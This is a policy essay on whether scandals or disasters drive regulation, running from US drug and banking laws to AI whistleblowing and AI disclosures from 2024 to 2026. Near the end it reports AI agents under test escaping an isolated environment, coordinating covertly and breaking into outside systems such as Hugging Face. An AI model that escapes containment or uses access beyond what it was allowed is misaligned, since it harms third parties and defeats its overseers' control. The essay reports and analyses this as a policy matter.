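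California is the most useful case for separating these explanations, because the companies are based there and are well placed to lobby its legislature. Mactaggart had a draft, but he could also put it to the voters through a ballot initiative, without the legislature's approval. The sponsors of the Honest Ads Act had a draft, a scandal and Facebook's endorsement, but they could not force a vote.

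## Do disasters produce stronger laws than scandals?

The same Facebook scandals led to laws in some places and not in others, so comparing laws across countries reveals little about which events produce strong ones. Comparing laws passed by one legislature for one industry is more useful. The US Congress, for example, has passed several major laws on drugs and on finance after different kinds of events.

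| Law | What came before it | Main new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Magazine exposés of patent medicines | No adulterated or falsely labelled products |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | More than 100 deaths from one medicine | Proof that a new drug is safe, before sale |
| Drug Amendments, 1962 | Birth defects abroad and a newspaper story at home | Proof that a new drug works, before sale |
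| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Accounting frauds and two huge bankruptcies | Oversight of auditors |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | A financial crisis, then a scandal about a bank | Limits on banks' trading, a consumer agency |

The drug laws are easier to rank than the financial ones. Under the first drug law, officials had to catch a bad product after it went on sale, whereas the other two required the company to prove something before selling a product.

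### The elixir

In the early 1930s a company could legally sell a poisonous medicine without testing it. *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, Arthur Kallet and Fred Schlink's exposé of the weaknesses of the 1906 act, became a bestseller in 1933 and started an attempt to change the law. Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, knew both men and got President Franklin Roosevelt's permission to have a new law drafted.

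Cavers, one of the drafters, later described the result in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He seldom doubted that Congress would pass some law. The industries expected one too, and tried to keep it narrow enough to leave their business alone while persuading the public that something had been done. The bill got little public attention. In five years *The New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Magazines that had campaigned for the 1906 act were now silent or hostile, which Cavers blamed largely on their fear of losing advertising. The book had therefore led to a bill, but had not caused a scandal big enough to get it passed.

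The drafters had instructions to keep the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after they happened. Cavers thought licensing would protect consumers much better, but that anything more ambitious than the original bill "would not have been politically practicable".

In the summer of 1937, the chief chemist of the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked very well against streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine reports that the company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they and their helpers recovered all of the 240 gallons except about six, which had killed more than 100 people.

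The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no case. Congress then added a section to the stalled bill that required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. For new drugs, this was close to what Cavers had thought impracticable, so the deaths seem to have made the law stricter as well as speeding its passage.

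Earlier deaths alone had not been enough to make Congress act, though. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, pointed out at the time that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years, and that a common pain remedy was destroying patients' livers. The agency's "Chamber of Horrors" had included a radium tonic that killed its users slowly. The elixir, by contrast, killed its victims within two months, many of them children with sore throats, and the cause of their deaths was clear.

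### Thalidomide

The 1962 law followed a disaster that happened mostly outside the United States. Thalidomide, which doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. The United States had an estimated 17 such births. An American company, Richardson-Merrell, had applied to sell the drug there, but Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, thought its safety was unproven and refused to let the company hurry her. The section that Congress had added after the elixir deaths allowed her to hold the drug back.

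Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had by then been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years. He had started with prices, but the final law moved far from that aim (Wilkening 2019). By the summer of 1962 his bill was losing momentum, so he alerted the press to thalidomide. On 15 July *The Washington Post* published a story by Morton Mintz headlined "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". That summer, readers also learned that the company had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials on about 20,000 patients. President John F. Kennedy signed the amendments on 10 October.

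It is hard to say whether the thalidomide case was a disaster or an exposé. Mintz recalls in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64* that American newspapers had already reported the birth defects abroad. His own story was about an American catastrophe that had not happened. Congress therefore acted on a near miss, which is better than the casualties view would predict. The near miss was unusually convincing, though, because anyone who doubted what the drug would have done to American children could look at the children it had harmed in Europe.

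The best-known rule in the amendments required companies to supply "substantial evidence" that a new drug worked, in addition to the proof of safety already required (FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*). Alarm over thalidomide got the bill moving, but the complaint was that the drug caused birth defects, which doesn't lead to a demand for proof that drugs work. Nobody was complaining that it failed as a sedative. The preparation view explains the rule better, since Kefauver had been collecting evidence against the industry long before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

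### Does proof before sale need a disaster?

The three drug laws suggest that a law addresses the particular complaint that prompted it. Samuel Hopkins Adams's articles of 1905 showed that patent medicine makers were hiding their ingredients, and the obvious remedy was to ban false labels. Punishing the company for a bad label could not help the people who had drunk the elixir. Only a check before sale would have saved them. Such a check also costs honest companies money and delays good drugs, which is a reason to expect legislators to impose it only when they are frightened.

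Three laws are little evidence, however, and their order could have produced the same pattern whatever had triggered them. Law and Libecap place the 1906 act in the period when the federal government was only beginning to displace the states as the main regulator of the economy. Congress had taken 27 years to agree on honest labels, so it was unlikely to make federal chemists approve every new medicine, even if a hundred people had just died. By 1938 Roosevelt's New Deal had made federal control of industry much more familiar.

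Each law also built on the one before. The drafters of the 1930s had decades of failed prosecutions to learn from, and in 1962 Congress only had to add a second requirement to an application that companies were already submitting. If the elixir had come first and the magazine articles last, the laws might still have grown stricter over time.

The FDA says 1938 was "neither the first nor the last time" that Congress finished a public health bill only after a therapeutic disaster. That remark covers only disasters that led to laws, so it leaves out others, such as the one caused by dinitrophenol.

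Pesticides are a partial counterexample. After *Silent Spring*, Congress stopped manufacturers from selling products that the Department of Agriculture had refused to register, although nobody had shown that traces of pesticide in food were killing people. A book can lead to a stricter check before sale, at least where a registration system already exists. The exposure of Theranos, by contrast, left the FDA with less power to review laboratory tests than it had claimed before.

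### Enron, then WorldCom

Financial laws are harder to classify as responses to scandal or to disaster, because a financial scandal can itself cause serious damage. While a news report about a pesticide doesn't make it more poisonous, a company that admits to faking its profits can become worthless within weeks.

Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* argues that this bankruptcy alone would have led to a modest law. The Senate was almost evenly split, and a mild House bill by Representative Michael Oxley was the likely result. Then, on 25 June 2002, the telephone company WorldCom announced an investigation into its accounts, after an internal auditor had warned about them. It went bankrupt a month later, costing shareholders more than $180 billion.

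Senator Paul Sarbanes had a stricter bill, and the Senate majority leader now thought he could find 80 votes for it. Oxley worried about the mood, and said that "summary executions would get about 85 votes". The Dow Jones share index fell 390 points on the day negotiators from the two chambers first met. The final bill kept most of Sarbanes's provisions on auditing and corporate governance. The House passed it by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July, five weeks after WorldCom's announcement.

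WorldCom clearly made the law stronger, but it was a larger scandal of the same kind as Enron. The case is evidence that a second shock has more effect than a first, especially a few months before an election, but it can't show that disasters have more effect than scandals. Genova's *The "Appearance of Corruption" and "Pinstriped Crooks"* supports the preparation view. Politicians used Enron as proof of wider problems, which cleared the way for reforms they had already prepared, including a campaign finance law that had little to do with accounting.

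### Dodd-Frank and the Goldman hearing

Dodd-Frank followed a disaster, the 2008 financial crisis, which by some estimates cost Americans $20 trillion. Yet by April 2010 the Senate had still not begun floor debate on a reform bill. Culpepper told Grossmann that people had lost some of their focused anger since the crash, and that Senator Carl Levin revived it.

Levin's investigators spent more than two years on the financial crisis and gathered more than 50 million pages of documents. Bean (2016), who ran Levin's staff, reports in *Investigating the Financial Crisis* that the investment bank Goldman Sachs had sold its clients complicated investments that paid off if mortgages held their value, while betting heavily that they would not. On one of these, called Hudson, Goldman took the entire opposite bet and made $1.7 billion. An executive called another a "shitty deal" in an email. On 27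 April 2010 Levin questioned Goldman's executives for eleven hours and repeated the phrase many times. When he asked the chief financial officer, David Viniar, how he felt about such emails, Viniar answered, "I think that's very unfortunate to have on email" (Prospect).

Republicans began blocking debate on the bill the day before the hearing and gave up the day after it, on 28 April. According to Culpepper and Lee, they gave up because they did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television. Reports from that week give other reasons. Republicans stayed united on 28 April to block a third attempt to open debate. They relented later that day, according to UPI (2010), when their leader, Mitch McConnell, said that talks between the parties had ended and that Democrats had promised changes on bailouts. American Banker's *GOP Shifts Focus in Opposition to Reg Reform Bill* reported that Democrats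 had made concessions on bailouts on the day of the hearing.

Agri-Pulse's *Deadlock over* points to one senator, Susan Collins of Maine, who told reporters after the third vote that she would no longer help to block the bill. Collins sat on Levin's subcommittee, and the hearing may well have influenced her, though she kept voting with her party for a day afterward. The hearing and a concession could both explain her change of position, since embarrassed politicians often welcome a concession that lets them give way.

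A three-day blockade is weak evidence that the bill would have failed without the scandal. The scandal more plausibly affected what the law contained. Levin and Senator Jeff Merkley added the Volcker Rule, which limits the trading that banks do for their own profit, and Levin also won a ban on some conflicts of interest. The Goldman emails were about these practices. A 2016 experiment lends this some support. Culpepper and Lee, in *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, found that articles presenting Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, as the face of banking increased people's desire for regulation, though the experiment can't show what the public wanted in 2010.

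### Counting the restrictions

Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tried to measure the strictness of 25 important American banking laws from 1927 to 2010 by counting words that restrict what firms may do, such as "must" and "prohibited". The ten laws that Congress passed during a financial crisis, or within two years of one, had 1,220 such words on average. The other fifteen had an average of 339.

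That is a large difference, but it is between crises and quiet times, not crises and scandals. Romano left out Sarbanes-Oxley because it covers all kinds of business. One of her three crises also had much less effect than the others. According to *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, crisis laws tend to come from more liberal Congresses, which might have regulated more anyway. Romano also acknowledges that counting words is a limited measure, because a powerful rule can be short. "No one may sell a new drug until it is proved safe" would add almost nothing to the count.

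A strict law can also suit the firms it restricts, as Stigler's theory of regulation predicts. In an interview that Romano quotes, Blankfein said that heavy regulation acts as "a bit of a moat around our business" because it keeps new competitors out.

### Rivals or complements

Most of these laws were prompted by both a scandal and a disaster, so the two are not competing explanations. The elixir deaths rescued a bill that began with an exposé. Congress learned about thalidomide from a newspaper, WorldCom's fraud and collapse were part of the same event, and the Goldman emails Levin exposed would have drawn little attention without the crash. Only the drug provisions of 1906 came from exposure without a recent disaster, and they were the weakest of the drug rules.

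A disaster seems to prove that the harm is real, while a scandal suggests which practice to forbid, as with the explosion and the leaked memos at the hypothetical chemical plants.

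## Can a future AI risk be exposed?

Chicago's meat was already dirty when Upton Sinclair wrote about it, and General Motors had already hired its detectives when senators heard about them. An AI catastrophe, such as a system escaping human control or helping a terrorist make a biological weapon, is still a forecast. Rachel Carson's warning about cancer was a forecast too, but she could also point to dead robins. There are good reasons to doubt that an exposé based only on a forecast can achieve much.

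### No victim and no example

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to pay for one six-year-old girl's operation, but hardly react to news that without a new tax, hospitals will get worse and a few more patients will die. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. In an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, people who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave about twice as much to charity as those who read statistics about hunger in Africa.

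The effect may be weaker than the original experiment suggested. A larger repeat in 2023 did not find it, and Culpepper and Lee saw little sign of it in their surveys. But even the people who read statistics in the experiment were reading about hunger that already existed, while a future AI catastrophe has no victims yet to count or photograph.

People also judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s. Flying seems more dangerous just after a plane crash. For AI escaping human control, the examples that come to mind are mostly from films. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the risk as "once the stuff of science fiction".

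Americans object much more readily to the part of AI they can see. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac University, said AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". But rules about where companies may put data centres would do little about biological weapons.

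### Smoke under the door

Suppose an expert correctly says that a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Nine times out of ten there will be no disaster, and she will look like an alarmist. The company can also find another expert who puts the chance at 1 per cent, and a newspaper cannot tell its readers which expert is right.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that warning signs would never settle such disputes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students alone in the room responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent. In Yudkowsky's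 view, people in a group try to appear calm for fear of looking foolish, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. Yudkowsky expected AI to produce only evidence like smoke, which is "always going to be arguable". For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought.

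Yudkowsky was writing about whether people would agree that AGI was close and start working to make it safe, but his argument also suggests how an exposé could help pass laws. If an alarm works because everybody hears it at once, and not because it is good evidence, a scandal might work as one. A report that an AI company had hidden a test result would let a cautious congressman say in public that he was worried, even though it would not prove that a catastrophe was near.

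One reader commented on the essay that people obey fire alarms largely because schools have drilled them since childhood. Legislators can similarly decide in advance which sign requires action, as American legislators did in the pesticide law that was applied to DDT.

### Technical evidence and open warnings

The result of an AI safety test means little until a specialist explains it, whereas the two men President Roosevelt sent to Chicago could see a hog slide into a privy. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) note in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that government agencies have few people qualified to explain such results. The best evidence may also be too dangerous to publish. A library could put the tobacco companies' memos online without making cigarettes more dangerous, but publishing exactly how a model helped with a weapon could help somebody build one.

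An exposé also needs a secret, but the leaders of AI companies discuss the danger openly. Ortutay and Sanders report that by October 2026 some of them were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Tobacco executives swore that nicotine was not addictive, so an old memo could contradict them. A leaked memo warning that an AI model might escape human control would only repeat what the company's chief executive had told reporters.

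But a general warning can leave the details hidden. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty under American law to tell the public, unless the discovery involves something like a data breach or harm to consumers. The public may therefore know that the industry's leaders are worried without knowing what their recent tests found. Openness also removes an excuse, because an executive who has said that the technology could kill millions can hardly claim ignorance after skipping a safety test.

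### Exposing conduct in the present

Reporters can investigate what a company is doing now, even if the harm lies years ahead. They can find out whether managers skipped a test, broke a promise, silenced staff or ignored a warning, as they did at the plant with the sticking valve. Deception can also give regulators a case. According to Merken and Scarcella, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue an AI company that concealed known dangers or made false claims about its safeguards.

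Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers. The wrongdoing was still going on in 80 per cent of the cases, and at least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers knew its general scope and nature. Fraud and safety violations were the most common types. An employee who fears what next year's model might do knows much less. However, the sample leaves out failed attempts, so it cannot show how often people with vaguer fears try to speak out.

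A writer on AI could also try to make the uncertain harm vivid, as Rachel Carson did with the fable that opens *Silent Spring*, but would have no equivalent of the bird deaths that Carson cited as evidence.

### Rewriting a forecast as a story

The sentence "This model may have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster" gives a reader nothing to picture and nobody to blame. An invented newspaper report about the same model might read as follows:

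> On 3 March a safety test called Harbor found that the model would help users design a biological weapon if they worded their requests cleverly. The company had promised never to release a model that failed Harbor. Two engineers asked for six weeks to fix the problem. David Marsh, the head of product, replied, "Launch Tuesday, rerun Harbor later."

The second version has a culprit, a date and a document. Other reporters can check it by obtaining the email and do not have to settle how likely a disaster is. Readers can be angry that Marsh broke a promise without understanding how the test worked. The company can still argue that Harbor was a poor test, but would then have to explain why it had promised to rely on the test.

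The story does not show how large the risk was, though, so a reader cannot tell whether Marsh accepted a 10 per cent chance of disaster or a one-in-a-million chance. If engineers later decide that Harbor exaggerated the danger, the whole story may seem discredited, even if the model is dangerous in other ways. The story also leaves out any rival whose model is just as dangerous but which never ran such a test.

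The story could also lead to a remedy that deals with Marsh more than with the risk. The company could dismiss him, apologise and leave the model on sale. Suppose that five companies, including Marsh's, have each released a model with an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one model does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If the scandal halves the risk at Marsh's company alone, the total falls only to about 38 per cent. A rule that halved the risk at all five would reduce it to about 23 per cent.

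The story could still lead to such a rule if somebody had one ready. A senator with a bill requiring every developer to pass an independent test before release could cite Marsh's email as proof that companies will not keep to their own tests. The email would not prove that the senator's test was good, or that passing it would make a model safe.

### What voters already think

Marsh's email would cause a scandal only if readers already cared about AI safety. Culpepper and Lee's theory depends on this latent opinion, and polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that many Americans hold it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent of the 2,140 adults in an AP-NORC poll held that view, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial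 Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Readers would also readily blame the leaders of AI companies, since 74 per cent had little or no trust in them.

Far fewer people were ready to base their vote on the issue. In an October AP-NORC poll that let respondents name several issues as among the most important to their vote, 35 per cent named AI and 85 per cent named the economy, according to EconoTimes. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) shows that on election day about four in ten voters called the economy the single most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

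One would expect strong opinions and low salience if the opinion is latent, but also if people are simply agreeing with a reasonable-sounding proposal that has no downside for them. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development but not higher prices or a lead for China, and Downs would expect some of the 86 per cent to change their minds once they heard about the drawbacks.

The danger a story describes also matters. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. A report that a model would help a terrorist might therefore reach a larger audience than a report that a model had tried to escape.

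Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who worry about this had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives had stayed almost the same, at 44 per cent. If fear of AI comes to be seen as liberal, a corporate scandal about AI will lose its main advantage, which is that no party wants to defend the company.

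### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Marsh's email would probably reach a newspaper only if an employee leaked it. At least 90 per cent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and more than 40 per cent had feared retaliation. An engineer at Marsh's company could reasonably fear it too, because many whistleblower laws do not cover reports of a danger that is legal, a gap that Bullock and Arnold wanted to close.

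LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* considers a case much like Marsh's, in which a company releases a model despite a test showing that it could help someone make a biological weapon. California's general whistleblower law covers staff at most of the leading developers, but it protects only reports of violations of a law or regulation, so it does not protect an employee who warns the government about the model if releasing it is legal. Wilson and colleagues add that 44 states bar employers from firing people for disclosures in the public interest, but courts have required the employee to identify a specific statute that the employer violated.

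Illinois has a broader law, which protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. California has since given some employees of AI companies similar protection, though LawAI criticised an early draft for covering only a short list of catastrophes. That draft would probably not have protected an employee who found that a model gave excellent advice on bombing people with ordinary explosives.

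Secrecy rules create a further risk. Companies often make employees sign broad confidentiality agreements, and a test result may count as a trade secret. Federal law lets people disclose trade secrets to an official or a lawyer, but only in confidence and only to report a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who reported a danger that broke no law could therefore be sued as well as fired. The exemption would not protect her if she went to a newspaper, even if the company had broken the law.

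Some of this secrecy is justified. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure, a company could obtain its rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and enemies could learn how to copy a dangerous capability. But if the law protects only confidential reports, public exposés depend on people willing to break their contracts. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who said in an anonymous survey that for urgent concerns an anonymous disclosure to journalists "might be the most effective approach", although they would have preferred a proper channel.

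Even good whistleblower protection can be slow. A federal law specifically protects aviation whistleblowers, yet the government took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by one of them, John Barnett of the aircraft maker Boeing. In that time, an AI company facing a similar complaint would have replaced the model several times.

The broken promise about Harbor might let Marsh's engineers get around the gap. In 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing that a company misleads its investors when it fails to keep its public safety commitments. Federal law protects people who report that a company has misled investors. But Wilson and colleagues point out that if a company built equally dangerous models and made no safety commitments, its employees would have nothing to report. The prospect of scandal therefore gives a cautious company lawyer a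 reason to advise against promising to run Harbor.

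## What did AI disclosures achieve from 2024 to 2026?

Between 2024 and 2026, disclosures about AI companies made some of them change their rules, and California passed whistleblower protection for some of their staff. No major federal proposal on frontier AI had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Date | What became public | Legal result by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI's exit agreements | None; the company withdrew the terms |
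| June 2024 | "Right to Warn" letter from 13 current and former AI employees | Whistleblower protection in California in 2025; a federal bill still pending in August 2026 |
| August 2025 | Meta's rules on what chatbots could say to children | Federal and state inquiries; bills on chatbots and minors |
| September 2026 | A researcher's warning as he left Anthropic | New support for federal bills, none passed |
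| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers | A letter from 20 House Democrats |

Congress reacted most strongly in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone. Two months earlier, AI systems that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's computers, so lawmakers may have been reacting to the break-in as much as to Coxon's warning.

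### Contracts that kept employees quiet

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his shares at nearly $2 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within days, and the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

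The story involved a document and a man who stood to lose a fortune, and OpenAI could fix the problem by sending letters. But no regulator had made it send them, and nothing stopped another AI company from using the same contract.

In June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked the companies to drop such agreements, to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The letter described no particular incident, and legislators were slow to act on it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act eleven months later, and California's law came four months after that.

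### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after the reporter asked about them. Reuters also reported on a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had been failing since a stroke. He was fatally injured in a fall while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman.

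Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day. Within two weeks, 44 state attorneys general had written to Meta and other AI companies, and in September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children from their chatbots. In October Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban chatbot companions for minors. Senators were still introducing such bills the following summer, including one called the CHAT Act 2.0 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

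Officials responded to the Meta document within days, compared with almost a year for the "Right to Warn" letter. The problem with Meta's rules was clear without a forecast. Officials also faced other pressure. The man in New Jersey was an adult, so the rules on children had not harmed him, but later that August the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots in October, but a state senator had introduced the bill in January, months before Reuters obtained the document.

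### A resignation on X

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon argued the companies' safety work was inadequate, though he did not call it fake. It says he also argued that researchers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

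Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). This is surprising because he had published no document or test result, and leaders of AI companies had been giving similar warnings for years.

Coxon's warning may have stood out because a senior colleague publicly agreed with it. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Hubinger's reply with making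 the warning hard for lawmakers to dismiss as activism.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, with statements from lawmakers who seldom took a strong part in AI debates.

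Others attacked the warning or the man who gave it. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall on 10 September that the story had become "a lot more complicated", and the site tagged the article "AI fearmongering". President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

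Coxon had given up his shares in Anthropic when he left, so a financial motive is unlikely, though he could still have had a political one. He had been there for only four months, so a critic could reasonably ask how much he knew about the company. Hubinger still worked there and had much more to lose, so his agreement made both points less important, but neither man could show that the forecast was right.

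### Did the resignation produce a Senate bill?

Two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators of both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites Gold's sources as saying Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. The News International went further and credited Coxon's letter with bringing the three senators together.

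At least two of the senators, Thune and Klobuchar, had been working together for years. They introduced an AI bill on 15 November 2023 (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill*, 2023). The Commerce Committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on 18 December 2024 (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, 2024), but that Congress ended about two weeks later. Senate aides told Roll Call that the new bill built on the old one (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

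Work on the new bill had also begun at least five weeks before Coxon resigned, and Klobuchar and Thune already planned to bring it forward in September. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Klobuchar told a hearing on 30 July 2026 that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess. Thune told Reuters that month that he had already been working on the bill for "quite a while".

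The resignation could still have changed the bill's contents. The 2023 version aimed to increase transparency and accountability for the "highest-impact applications" of AI. By September 2026 the negotiators were discussing much stronger powers. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that these would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable care to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block the release of a dangerous model, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

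But by 11 September, three days after Coxon's post, Reuters had reported the plan to block models. Two Senate aides also described the duty to prevent catastrophes that week, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Negotiators from two parties are unlikely to have come up with these measures and agreed to discuss them in three days. Nobody had published the bill's text by mid-September, so outsiders could not compare drafts from before and after the resignation.

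The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. Cruz had spent much of the previous year trying to keep states from regulating AI, and the Senate had rejected his proposal 99 to 1. His support for a federal law was therefore less of a change in position than it seemed.

The senators did not introduce the bill the following week. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Coxon's warning had probably made the talks more urgent, but it did not resolve the negotiators' disagreements.

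### The break-in came first

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had deliberately left some safeguards off. The models worked as agents, able to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. They were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got out and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack.

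| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Date on Representative Jay Obernolte's draft of a frontier AI law |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility; Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing models |
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28 July | More than 1,000 AI company employees ask for ways to slow development if necessary |
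| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three companies; Klobuchar promises a bill |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 14 September | Trump calls the danger a hoax |
| 15 September | Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their bill |
| 29 September | Cruz and Klobuchar say that talks have stalled |

Members introduced most of the bills in July, which suggests that the break-in prompted them, but it cannot explain all of them. Warner introduced his on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, so his staff must have written most of it beforehand. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) was more than six weeks old when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan then introduced a frontier AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

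Lawmakers' writing also points to the break-in. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a vote on a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they argued in a letter to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger to computer systems. No company disputed that the agents were real, whereas Coxon had offered an opinion about the future.

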